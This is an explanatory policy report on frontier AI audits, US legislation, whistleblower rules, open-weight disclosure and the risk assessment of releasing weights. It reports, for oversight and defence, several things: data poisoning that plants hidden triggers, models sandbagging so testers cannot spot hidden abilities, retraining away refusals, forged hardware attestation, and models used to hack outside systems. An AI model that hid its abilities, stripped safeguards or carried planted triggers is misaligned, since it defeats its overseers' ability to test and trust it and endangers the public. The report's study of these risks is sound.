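The order of the dates is also odd, because the companies are to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will assess. That could be useful if the auditors help identify weak standards early. Each company sets its own standards, so the accord has much the same weakness as the Illinois audit. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish shared standards and best practices, which could make their audits easier to compare.

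*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord as making self-regulation Washington's response to a series of alarming safety failures. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". The text leaves open the possibility of making the commitments law later. In its present form, the accord could not replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules only if they require equivalent audits and incident reports.

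### What public-interest groups want from Congress

On 16 September, two weeks before the accord, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders and members of the Senate. Their letter addresses the main weakness of the Illinois law by asking Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding and enforceable safety standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that signed the letter, published it. The signatories range from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies, and include groups such as Encode and the Future of Life Institute that already monitor developers' promises.

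The letter also calls for mandatory, independent audits and for more examination of models before companies deploy them, publicly or internally. An annual audit could miss a model that a company trains, uses in-house and replaces between audits. The signatories want federal law to set a minimum that states can add to. The hardest parts of the plan are deciding what the standards should contain and which agency should write them, and the signatories leave both open.

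Cost is one objection to compulsory audits. At the estimated prices, an audit at the lowest assurance level would cost the smallest company that Illinois covers 0.06% to 0.12% of its revenue. The fee is therefore a weak argument against auditing large developers. Staff time, delayed releases and the risk of leaks could cost them much more, particularly if several governments demanded separate audits.

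A more serious objection is that auditors lack agreed standards. During the Illinois debate, Senator John Curran complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from doing the audits. Legislators then added rules on auditors' competence and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. Ninia Linero of TechNet, which represents technology companies, still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. CNHI reports that the amendments drew on requests from the state's emergency agency, the advocacy group Secure AI, Senate Republicans and Anthropic, which the law will cover.

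The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposed federal framework, including third-party audits, depend on prerequisites that OpenAI didn't state. A government that orders audits before anyone has settled how to do them may get reports of little value. But auditors can already check factual matters, such as whether a company followed a written procedure, and the Illinois audit consists largely of such checks. A law that required auditors to certify a model as safe would be much harder to justify today.

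Opponents of state laws also warn of conflicting requirements. Alliance for the Future's *After Reconciliation*, written after the Senate rejected a plan to override state AI rules, argued that businesses would have to guess what each state allowed. Americans for Prosperity's *Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) proposed overriding state rules for a limited time while Congress develops a national framework. The three frontier laws are too similar to give this warning much support yet, but it would carry more weight if other states demanded different audits. A temporary override would also leave developers with fewer binding duties than they have now if Congress failed to agree on a replacement.

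Congress has struggled to agree on a federal AI law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bill that people involved considered the only viable option before 2027 (Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further and ban superintelligence, while Representative Ro Khanna wanted the government to certify new models.

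The Senate negotiators discussed a "duty of care", under which developers would have to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask developers for proof of this (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models, but it would override state AI laws (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)). The power to block a model would be far stronger than anything in the Illinois law. For the groups that wrote to the Senate, whether the bill was worth losing the state laws would depend on how often the government used that power and whether it required independent audits.

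Trump opposed regulation, and Congress had no consensus (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the negotiations had stalled by 29 September. The companies signed the White House accord the same day.

The sponsors of the state laws don't think the laws are enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), the lead legislators from California, New York and Illinois asked developers to agree among themselves on how fast to advance, with third parties able to verify that they kept to the agreement. The legislators argued that AI was likely to progress faster than governments could act. Their proposed agreement would also be voluntary, but auditors would be checking something more important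 than whether a company had followed its own framework.

### Evidence from employees

An attorney general who reads a redacted audit report needs a way to find out what is missing. Employees are often the best source, because they know which tests the company ran and which warnings it ignored. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor who relied on documents the company supplied might never have seen those warnings.

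Illinois bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Developers also can't use contracts to prevent these reports. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported the problem, and share the reports at least quarterly with directors and officers, except anyone accused in the report.

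These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If a salesperson, or an engineer who worked on something else, learned that the company was misleading the state, they would have to rely on Illinois's general whistleblower law. Outside contractors aren't covered either, because they are not employees, even though some of them test models for danger.

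Enforcement is weak too. The Act does not list retaliation among the violations that carry a fine, and it gives nobody a private right to sue. An employee who has just lost a job may not be able to wait for the attorney general to act. In California, by contrast, covered employees can sue over retaliation, ask a court to stop it and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

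The Act also appears to cite the wrong section when it exempts employee reports from public-records requests. It refers to "Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Other exemptions may well protect the reports, but an employee worried about disclosure would have good reason to want the number corrected.

The Act protects employees who report to state and federal authorities, their managers or certain colleagues who can investigate, but it doesn't mention the outside auditor. An employee who told the auditor about a missing file might have less protection than one who told the manager responsible for it. Brundage and colleagues wanted staff to have a protected way to contact auditors, and Illinois could provide one by adding auditors to the list before the first audits begin.

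## What a developer must release for a model to be checkable

Even when audits are compulsory, the public has to rely on someone else's account of a model. Publishing the weights reduces that reliance, but the weights are only one part of a release, and companies that call their models open may have published very different amounts.

### What each part lets outsiders check

Releasing the weights gives outsiders white-box access to the model. They can, for example, train away its refusals to see what it could do without them. They can also keep an unchanging copy. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), which tested how well AI models reproduce Koreans' survey answers, notes that researchers can rerun an open-weight model indefinitely, whereas a hosted commercial model may drift. Some developers publish only the finished model and keep back the base model, the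 version before post-training. Outsiders then can't compare the two to measure what the safety training changed.

Outside testers can't use a model's weights without code to run them. When the Swiss AI Initiative released Apertus 1.5, a family of language models built by Swiss public institutions, the standard tools for running models did not yet support it, so the team published modified versions, as it explains in *Apertus v1.5 8B*. A tester who has to guess at the setup can't tell whether a strange answer comes from the model or from a mistake in the setup.

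Training code shows how the developer filtered the data and which settings it used. With the code, an outside programmer can check whether a filter for personal information works as described, which isn't possible from the description alone.

With access to the training data, outsiders can answer questions that they can't settle by prompting the model. They can search the data for benchmark questions the model may have memorised, private records, or instructions on making weapons. The Apertus project also published lists of websites that had blocked AI crawlers, so the owner of such a site can check whether the project left it out. A written description of the data is a much weaker substitute. Readers can learn from it that the developer used medical forums, for example, but not whether a particular patient's posts were included.

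Intermediate checkpoints are copies of the weights that the developer saved during training. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, released 1,707 of them with five small models on 30 November 2026 (Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*). Researchers can use them to find out when a model acquired an ability and what data it was learning from at the time. With only the final weights, they would have to infer this.

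Evaluation code records the exact prompts, number of attempts and grading rules behind a developer's scores. Small differences in any of these can change a result, so outsiders without the code may fail to reproduce an honest score or spot an inflated one. Outsiders also need the test questions. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published results for its Kimi K3 model on nearly 20 internal test sets, which nobody else can rerun unless the company releases the questions.

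Testers use documentation to learn what the developer intended, which faults the developer already knows about and where to look for others. The timing of its release also matters. For example, the technical report *Apertus 1.5* (2026) appeared in October, about three months after the weights, so early testers had to work without it.

Finally, the licence determines whether outsiders may legally modify the model, publish what they find and share their modified copies so that others can repeat the work. A developer can grant a permissive licence without full disclosure. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, half of the ten most-used models in a recent Mozilla report have licences that the initiative approves, but an approved licence alone does not make a model open source AI.

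### The dispute over data

The Open Source Initiative is best known for its Open Source Definition, a ten-point standard for software licences that dates from the 1990s. The standard has rules on several matters, including free redistribution and access to source code. It has none on training data, because ordinary programs have no training data.

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate standard for AI, *The Open Source AI Definition*. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the data, including any it can't share, and say where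 others can get the parts that are public or for sale. Checkpoints appear only as an example of what a developer might include.

A developer can withhold some of its data and still qualify as open source. The Open Source Initiative says in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that developers must share data that is legally open, but may describe data they can't pass on, such as a hospital's medical records. The description should be detailed enough for another hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

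There are good legal reasons for this exception. All Things Open, a website about open-source technology, notes that European law lets developers train on some copyrighted material but not redistribute it. In *Explaining the concept of Data information*, the Open Source Initiative adds that requiring projects to release such material would put open projects at a disadvantage to closed ones, which can train on it without disclosing it.

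Critics argue that a model is not open source unless its data is fully public, because otherwise nobody can reproduce it (Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion*). The Open Source Initiative replies that its software definition never required exact reproducibility either. It adds that the volunteers who helped write its AI definition considered training code more important than data for modifying a system.

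That reply is more convincing for people who want to modify a model than for people who want to check one. A second hospital can build a useful model from its own records, but it can't search the first hospital's records for errors or planted text. The definition is a reasonable standard for reuse, but an auditor should ask for more than it requires.

Others object to having a single pass mark. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, called the definition a "one size fits all" approach in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*. The digital policy group Open Future thought the definition was mainly useful for clarifying what does not count as open source, although it found the data rules contentious (*The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness*, 2024). OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* concluded that the definition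 "did not gain support" and that grading each part of a release was probably a better approach.

### Grading a release by its parts

The Model Openness Framework, which the Linux Foundation hosts, sorts releases into three classes. The lowest, Class III, requires the final weights, the model's architecture and basic documentation. Class II adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model. Class I also requires the training data, intermediate checkpoints and a research paper. Each class includes everything in the classes below it, so a developer can't make up for missing data with excellent documentation. The framework's main weakness is that developers largely assess their own releases.

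The European Open Source AI Index, which has roots at Radboud University in the Netherlands, covers more than 100 models. Its 14 criteria treat the data and weights of the base model separately from those of the finished model, so readers can easily see when a company has disclosed only the last stage of training. The index's editors argue that people should be wary of any simple claim of "open source AI" and should instead ask how open a model is.

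However, some of the 14 criteria have little to do with checking. When the index assessed the first version of Apertus in September 2025, it noted that the model had no peer-reviewed paper and was not yet available on Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. Neither gap prevents a specialist from examining the model. The index also has no separate criteria for evaluation code or intermediate checkpoints. A tester should therefore read the individual entries and ignore the overall rank.

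### Mozilla's count of 16 releases

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026 edition) examined 16 notable open releases and reported that none "ships the data recipe the OSI definition asks for". If that is right, outsiders can download many prominent models but can't establish what data they were trained on.

Beside this finding, Mozilla confusingly lists the ten points of the Open Source Initiative's old software definition, which has no data requirement. Mozilla must have taken that requirement from the Initiative's AI definition. This is probably a mistake in labelling rather than in the analysis, but anyone repeating the count with the ten printed points would find no data requirement to check.

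The result also depends heavily on which releases count as "notable". In the introduction to the same report, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, praises a Swiss consortium for releasing its model's weights, data and training code. Volunteers testing the Open Source Initiative's AI definition found five models that passed, including Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia, although the initiative says these were not certifications. Mozilla's finding therefore can't be true of open models in general.

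It is more useful as a finding about prominent models, which matter because people use them. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, had open weights in August 2026.

Mozilla has an interest in the subject because it campaigns for open AI. In the blog post announcing the first edition, it complained that open models earn only 4% of the revenue. The finding is more believable because it doesn't make the models Mozilla promotes look good, but it does support the case for spending more on fully open ones.

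### Three releases, part by part

The table compares Apertus 1.5, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The Swiss AI Initiative released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot released the model's weights on 27 July for developers to download, adapt and run (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025.

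| Part | Apertus 1.5 | Kimi K3 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not the base model |
| Running code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | Yes | Partly: three supporting tools | No |
| Training data | Yes | No | No |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Partly: published for version 1.0 and promised for 1.5 | No | No |
| Evaluation code | Partly: many of the tests are public | Partly: results, some from private tests | Partly: code for a few public tests |
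| Documentation | Yes | Partly: detailed on design and training methods | Partly: little on training |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, plus an acceptable use policy | Moonshot's own licence | Apache 2.0, plus a usage policy |

Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use and modification. Moonshot's licence lets people use Kimi K3 freely for internal research and in products for end users, but sets separate terms for other uses. Moonshot's announcement, carried by 华尔街见闻 as *Kimi K3开放日*, lists the weights, a technical report and three tools for training large models efficiently. It does not list the training data or the full code that produced Kimi K3.

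Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, called OpenAI's gpt-oss a prominent example of a model with open weights and a permissive licence but "minimal disclosure otherwise". Ai2's OLMo ranked first on Artificial Analysis's openness index, though no model received full marks.

Kimi K3 and gpt-oss don't meet the data requirement in the Open Source Initiative's AI definition. Apertus does far better on data but might still fail the definition because of its download terms. Anyone downloading version 1.5 must share an email address and accept the acceptable use policy, while the definition requires that people be free to use a system "for any purpose" without asking permission. These terms would rarely hinder a tester, so a model can fail the definition and still be easier to check than almost any other.

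Outsiders also need hardware that can run the model. The Kimi K3 download is 1.56 terabytes, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026), so just holding the weights in memory would take 20 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model runs on a good laptop, so far more people can examine it, even though OpenAI disclosed less about how it built its model than Moonshot did.

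### Checking that the weights came from the stated data

A developer could publish a clean dataset and secretly train on other data too. Outsiders could check for this by retraining the model on the published dataset and comparing the results, which is realistic for small models. Ai2 says pre-training its smallest Olmicro model, with 275 million parameters, takes about a day on eight chips. The largest, with 2.7 billion parameters, takes about a week on 128 chips, or 112 times as much computing. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the training of Apertus's 70-billion-parameter model, let alone Kimi K3's.

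Checkpoints let a verifier test a developer's account of its training data by repeating only part of the training. The verifier picks two consecutive checkpoints, trains the earlier one on the data that the developer says came next, and checks whether the result matches the later one. Ai2 released an average of about 340 checkpoints for each Olmicro model. Suppose a developer had released that many and used secret data in a tenth of the intervals between them. A verifier who repeated 30 randomly chosen intervals, or about 9% of the training, would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one bad interval. If the developer had used secret data in just one interval, the chance would fall to about 9%.

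Even an honest re-run won't match exactly, because chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The verifier has to allow for small discrepancies, so a small amount of secret data could go undetected, and that could be enough to do harm. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a simple hidden trigger in models of several sizes.

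*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a further check, based on the fact that models briefly remember recent training examples better than older ones. If a checkpoint shows no such effect for the data it supposedly just learned from, the developer's account is probably false. The paper's methods caught every attack known at the time, but they were tested on models far smaller than today's leading ones. Retraining tests are therefore promising research tools but not yet a routine service. Outsiders can't attempt them on Kimi K3 or gpt-oss without the training data and checkpoints.

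### Checking what a hosted service runs

It is much easier to check that two copies of a model are identical. A standard program turns each file into a short code called a hash, and changing a single number in the weights changes the hash. If an auditor publishes the hash of the model it tested, anyone who downloads the model can confirm in minutes that their copy matches. The method is well established and costs almost nothing to use.

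But most people use open models through a hosting company and never see the weights file. Even the Korean survey study, which describes researchers' ability to rerun open-weight models as an advantage, used its open-weight model through a hosted service. A host could save money by substituting a smaller model or storing the weights at lower precision.

The statistical fingerprinting tests described earlier can catch such substitutions, but the tester needs a working copy of the model, which for Kimi K3 requires those 20 chips. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* links to a "Kimi Vendor Verifier", its tool for checking other hosts. Providing such a tool is sensible, but customers also need a way to check the developer's own service.

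Hardware attestation could give customers direct evidence that a host is running the published model. A processor that supports attestation holds a secret key installed at the factory. It calculates a hash of the software it has loaded, which can include the weights, and signs it with the key. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published model. Nvidia's recent AI chips support attestation, and some hosts already offer it, so it is closer to everyday use than retraining tests.

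The weakness of attestation is that the host has physical possession of the machine. In 2025 researchers demonstrated the TEE.fail attack, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD server processors. Someone with those keys could forge an attestation. Attestation therefore protects customers better against a careless host or a remote attacker than against a host determined to cheat.

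### Checking that the model is safe

An open release lets testers look for faults, but it doesn't show that there are none. The Open Source Initiative deliberately left safety out of its definition of open source AI and treats it as a separate question.

Full access makes some tests much stronger, since testers can remove a model's safeguards and examine what it does without them. But in the sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues, a team that could inspect and retrain five models still couldn't reliably tell which ones were hiding their abilities. Training data would help, because testers could search it for dangerous material, but they could still miss a harmful behaviour that the model had learned from thousands of individually harmless examples.

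No current method can verify that a large model is safe in general. Outsiders can at most test a particular version for particular dangers, publish that version's hash and let others try to disprove the results. If anyone modifies the model afterwards, it needs to be tested again.

### Computing power and public models

Some researchers doubt that openness changes who controls AI. Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue in *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* that even a fully open model depends on resources that a few large companies control. Developers need enormous computing power to train a model and to serve it to many people, and they usually rely on Nvidia's chips and on software that companies such as Meta and Google first developed. To win favourable regulation, large companies can also present themselves as open while keeping these advantages.

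In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, the most common problem with open models was the cost of computing and infrastructure, which 27% named. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Releasing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines, which spread it further but also left it dependent on firms with a lot of hardware.

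The argument applies less strongly to checking a model than to building one. A university that could not train a rival to gpt-oss can still test it. But checking a developer's claims about training data takes substantial computing power, and the largest open models are now expensive even to run.

Several governments are paying for alternatives. Researchers at ETH Zurich, EPFL and partner institutions trained Apertus on Alps, a public supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS, 2026). A separate service, the Public AI Inference Utility, hosts it for people without suitable hardware. The European Union funds 19 "AI Factories" that give startups and smaller firms free computing time. The European Commission's *Europe's Open-Source AI Landscape* cites TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model from a Latvian company, as an early result. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, from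 the newsletter consensusdrift, also lists Spain's ALIA and the EU's OpenEuroLLM among the European projects training models from scratch. In the United States, the National Science Foundation promised Ai2 $75 million in 2025 for open models, and Nvidia added $77 million.

These projects reduce dependence on commercial cloud companies but not on chipmakers. Alps runs on Nvidia chips, and Ai2 also used Nvidia chips for Olmicro. A public project also has to keep finding money for new versions, because an open model that falls far behind loses users. Public AI expects Apertus 2 in "months, not years" (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026).

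Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* that Apertus had passed four million downloads by its first anniversary, but weaknesses on key tasks still limited its competitiveness. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters as the largest Apertus model. Researchers can use Apertus and OLMo to develop checking methods and study how training data shapes behaviour, but the results may not hold for much larger models whose developers keep the data private.

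## Deciding whether to release a model's weights

Once a model's weights are published, the developer can do nothing about the copies people have already downloaded, whereas it can withdraw a chatbot, tighten its filters or ban a user after launch. The developer therefore has to judge the danger before releasing the weights, including the danger from versions that other people will make later.

### What changes once the weights are public

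*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) identifies five ways in which open-weight models differ from closed ones. More people can get them, change them freely and run them on their own machines. The developer can't take them back, and it can't see or moderate how people use them. Most of the benefits and dangers come from these properties. For example, no outside company sees a user's requests, which helps a hospital keep patient records private but also helps a fraudster avoid notice.

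Safeguards are weaker once a model's weights are released, because some of them are separate programs, such as filters, that a user can leave out. Others, such as the refusal of harmful requests, are in the weights, and a user can train them away. Most people lack the skill or the motive to do this. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, points out that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. It adds that people can also weaken safeguards by accident when they train a model further on harmless material.

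The developer of a closed model can fix a fault for all its customers at once. Once a model's weights are public, the developer can only publish a new version and hope that people install it, but users can repair the model themselves, even if the developer has lost interest or gone out of business.

### Estimating marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already cause with existing tools. A model that explains how a virus spreads adds little risk if an encyclopedia has the same explanation. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk, and one of their examples was using AI to find security flaws in software.

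The first step is to say exactly who might do what. Here, lone hackers, small groups or governments might use a model to search for flaws that let them break into computers. Calling this threat "cyberattacks" would be too broad, because writing malicious software is a separate threat that needs its own analysis.

The second step is to assess the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had automated tools for finding software flaws, and they need only one flaw they can exploit, while defenders have to protect against all of them. The third step is to list the existing defences. Organisations use several layers of security, search their own software for flaws, and pay outsiders who report them.

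The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open model to find software flaws automatically. They also compared open models with closed ones, where the company can monitor requests. Monitoring might not distinguish attackers from defenders, though, because both may ask the model to find the flaws in a program.

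The fifth step is to ask how easily society could defend itself against any new risk. Defenders can use the same models, and they usually have better access than attackers to the systems they protect. The final step is to state the assumptions behind the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

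They concluded that the marginal risk was low. But the method doesn't always favour release. When they applied it to fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk, because open image models had made such pictures much easier to produce and there was no good defence. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out or only partly completed some of the steps.

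The analysis of software flaws now needs updating. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. By September, an open model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, according to a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The report also cites public accounts of break-ins at several South Korean banks in late September and early October by an attacker using an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

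This kind of evidence was missing in 2024. It still doesn't establish how much the open model helped, because the attacker might have succeeded with other tools. But developers can no longer rely on the old finding that the marginal risk is low, and the assumption that defenders have better tools now matters much more.

Even a perfect estimate of the added risk would not settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method provides no way to weigh that risk against the benefits of release or the downsides of withholding the model. The method also can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

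### When small increases add up

Comparing each new model only with those already available can hide a large increase in danger over time. Suppose the best open model succeeds at 20% of the tasks in a test of dangerous abilities, and developers consider an increase of three percentage points too small to matter. After ten releases that each add three points, people can download a model that succeeds at 50%, even though every developer judged its own increase acceptable.

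Each open release raises the baseline, which makes the comparison easier for the next model to pass. In 2025, OpenAI judged its gpt-oss models partly by comparing them with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. A year later, Thinking Machines judged its model Inkling against the open models then available, including gpt-oss.

Each developer can reasonably argue that if criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one deprives honest users and does little to stop the criminals. But a series of individually reasonable decisions can lead to a result that none of the developers would have chosen. A single company can't prevent this, particularly if its competitors are in countries with different rules.

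Developers can at least see how risk accumulates across releases by comparing a new model with a fixed baseline, such as the open models available on 1 January 2025, as well as with the latest ones. They also need an absolute limit on risk that applies however many similar models are already available. OpenAI's researchers recommended considering absolute risk for this reason, and Z.ai and Concordia AI want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

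### Testing the version an attacker would build

Developers have often tested open models by counting how many harmful requests they refuse. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this measures the released version, while a determined attacker would retrain it first. So before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models, the researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could.

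They imagined an attacker with expert staff and a seven-figure computing budget who could not build such a model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles, mostly from public competitions.

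| Test | Result for retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | One point better than OpenAI's closed o3 model on one test, worse on the others |
| Biology tests run with SecureBio | Similar to o3 on average; about 3–5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Slight improvement, within the margin of error; below o3 |
| Simulated attacks on computer networks | No successes without hints, and none for o3 either |

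OpenAI had already judged o3 below the "high" level of danger in its safety framework. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological risk from open models but would not significantly advance the frontier, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

The researchers retrained their own model, gpt-oss, but not its open competitors, which might also have improved. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. They also used small training sets and gave the model only basic tools, which could have made it look safer. Attackers can keep looking for better ways to use a model after its release, so a test before release may underestimate what the same weights will be able to do a year later.

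The main evidence came from the company that wanted to release the model, although SecureBio helped with some of the tests. This is still much better than usual. Most technical reports on frontier open-weight models include no tests of this kind, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

Thinking Machines did something similar before releasing Inkling and a smaller version in July 2026. It trained versions that complied with harmful requests, and four outside organisations tested Inkling. The company reported in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that removing the safeguards gave no new help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with existing open models. Its account gives no scores, so readers can't judge how close the comparison was.

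### Safeguards that survive retraining

Deciding whether to release weights would be easier if developers could build safeguards that users couldn't remove. One approach is to keep the model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. Some learned from the full training data and others from a version without documents that might teach skills related to biological weapons.

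The researchers searched the training data for documents containing at least two words from a list of suspicious terms. In one version of the method, they removed every flagged document. In another, a small AI model checked some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. Models trained on the filtered data did much worse on questions about dangerous biology than models trained on unfiltered data, and about as well on unrelated subjects.

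The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still had much less of it than the unfiltered one. Other researchers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. Training on unrelated text quickly undid a competing safeguard, but the filtered models kept their resistance.

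This is strong evidence that filtering can outlast safeguards added after training, but the result has limits. Each attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, far less computing than the attacker in OpenAI's study had available. The models were much smaller and less capable than today's leading ones. The team mainly tested factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions, but an attacker would also need practical skill.

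The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Adding a second safeguard helped, but none of the combinations withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can find the right document may not need the model's help to use it. That is less reassuring if the model can combine many documents that a novice could not understand.

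OpenAI tried a milder approach, roughly halving the amount of some biological material in gpt-oss's training data, and found no substantial effect on the model's biological abilities. This may be because the same facts appear in many documents, so a model can learn them from the half that remains.

Research published in 2026 has not produced a safeguard that reliably survives retraining. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods for making a trained model forget dangerous knowledge still withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. In their November framework, Z.ai and Concordia AI describe filtering as one of the most durable defences. They also mention an experimental method that confines selected abilities to separate parts of a model so that the developer can remove those parts before release. Researchers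 have demonstrated this method only on a small scale.

Filtering training data probably works better against biological misuse than against hacking. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific findings in particular documents, which a developer could leave out. Finding security flaws relies heavily on general programming skill, which few developers would give up. Filtering is the best safeguard for open models, but it may work least well against hacking, the fastest-growing threat.

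Attackers barely need to remove the safeguards from some leading open models. The Decoder reported that when the American and British government institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking.

### The letter of 24 July

The release of Kimi K3 in July made the technical dispute over open weights political. The model performed nearly as well as American frontier models, and reports soon followed that some US officials were considering restrictions on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. At about the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about the dangers of powerful open models. Critics including the White House adviser David Sacks said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that such warnings could lead to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest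 companies from competition.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published on 24 July by 25 companies and groups, urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. The first signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Palantir, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Google and OpenAI signed within days, and the letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

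In an open letter, a technology coalition compared open-weight models to open-source software, which now runs much of the internet. It argued that startups, universities and public bodies could adapt an existing model without paying to train their own, and could keep control of their data. It also argued that closed models are not inherently safe, since they can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026)). But it admitted that developers may have little oversight of how people reuse published weights, and that modified versions can be hard to identify (EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026)).

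The comparison with open-source software fairly describes the benefits of releasing weights, but it is a weaker argument about safety. Open-source programmers can usually find and correct the line of code that causes a fault, but nobody can yet locate a dangerous ability in a model's weights that precisely. Someone who removes a model's safeguards also has no reason to share a fix.

The number of signatories is also weak evidence that they are right, since many of them profit from wider use of open models. OpenAI and Google are more interesting signatories because they mostly sell access to closed models. But signing did not commit them to releasing the weights of their best models, and OpenAI could warn about the most powerful open models and oppose a broad restriction without contradicting itself.

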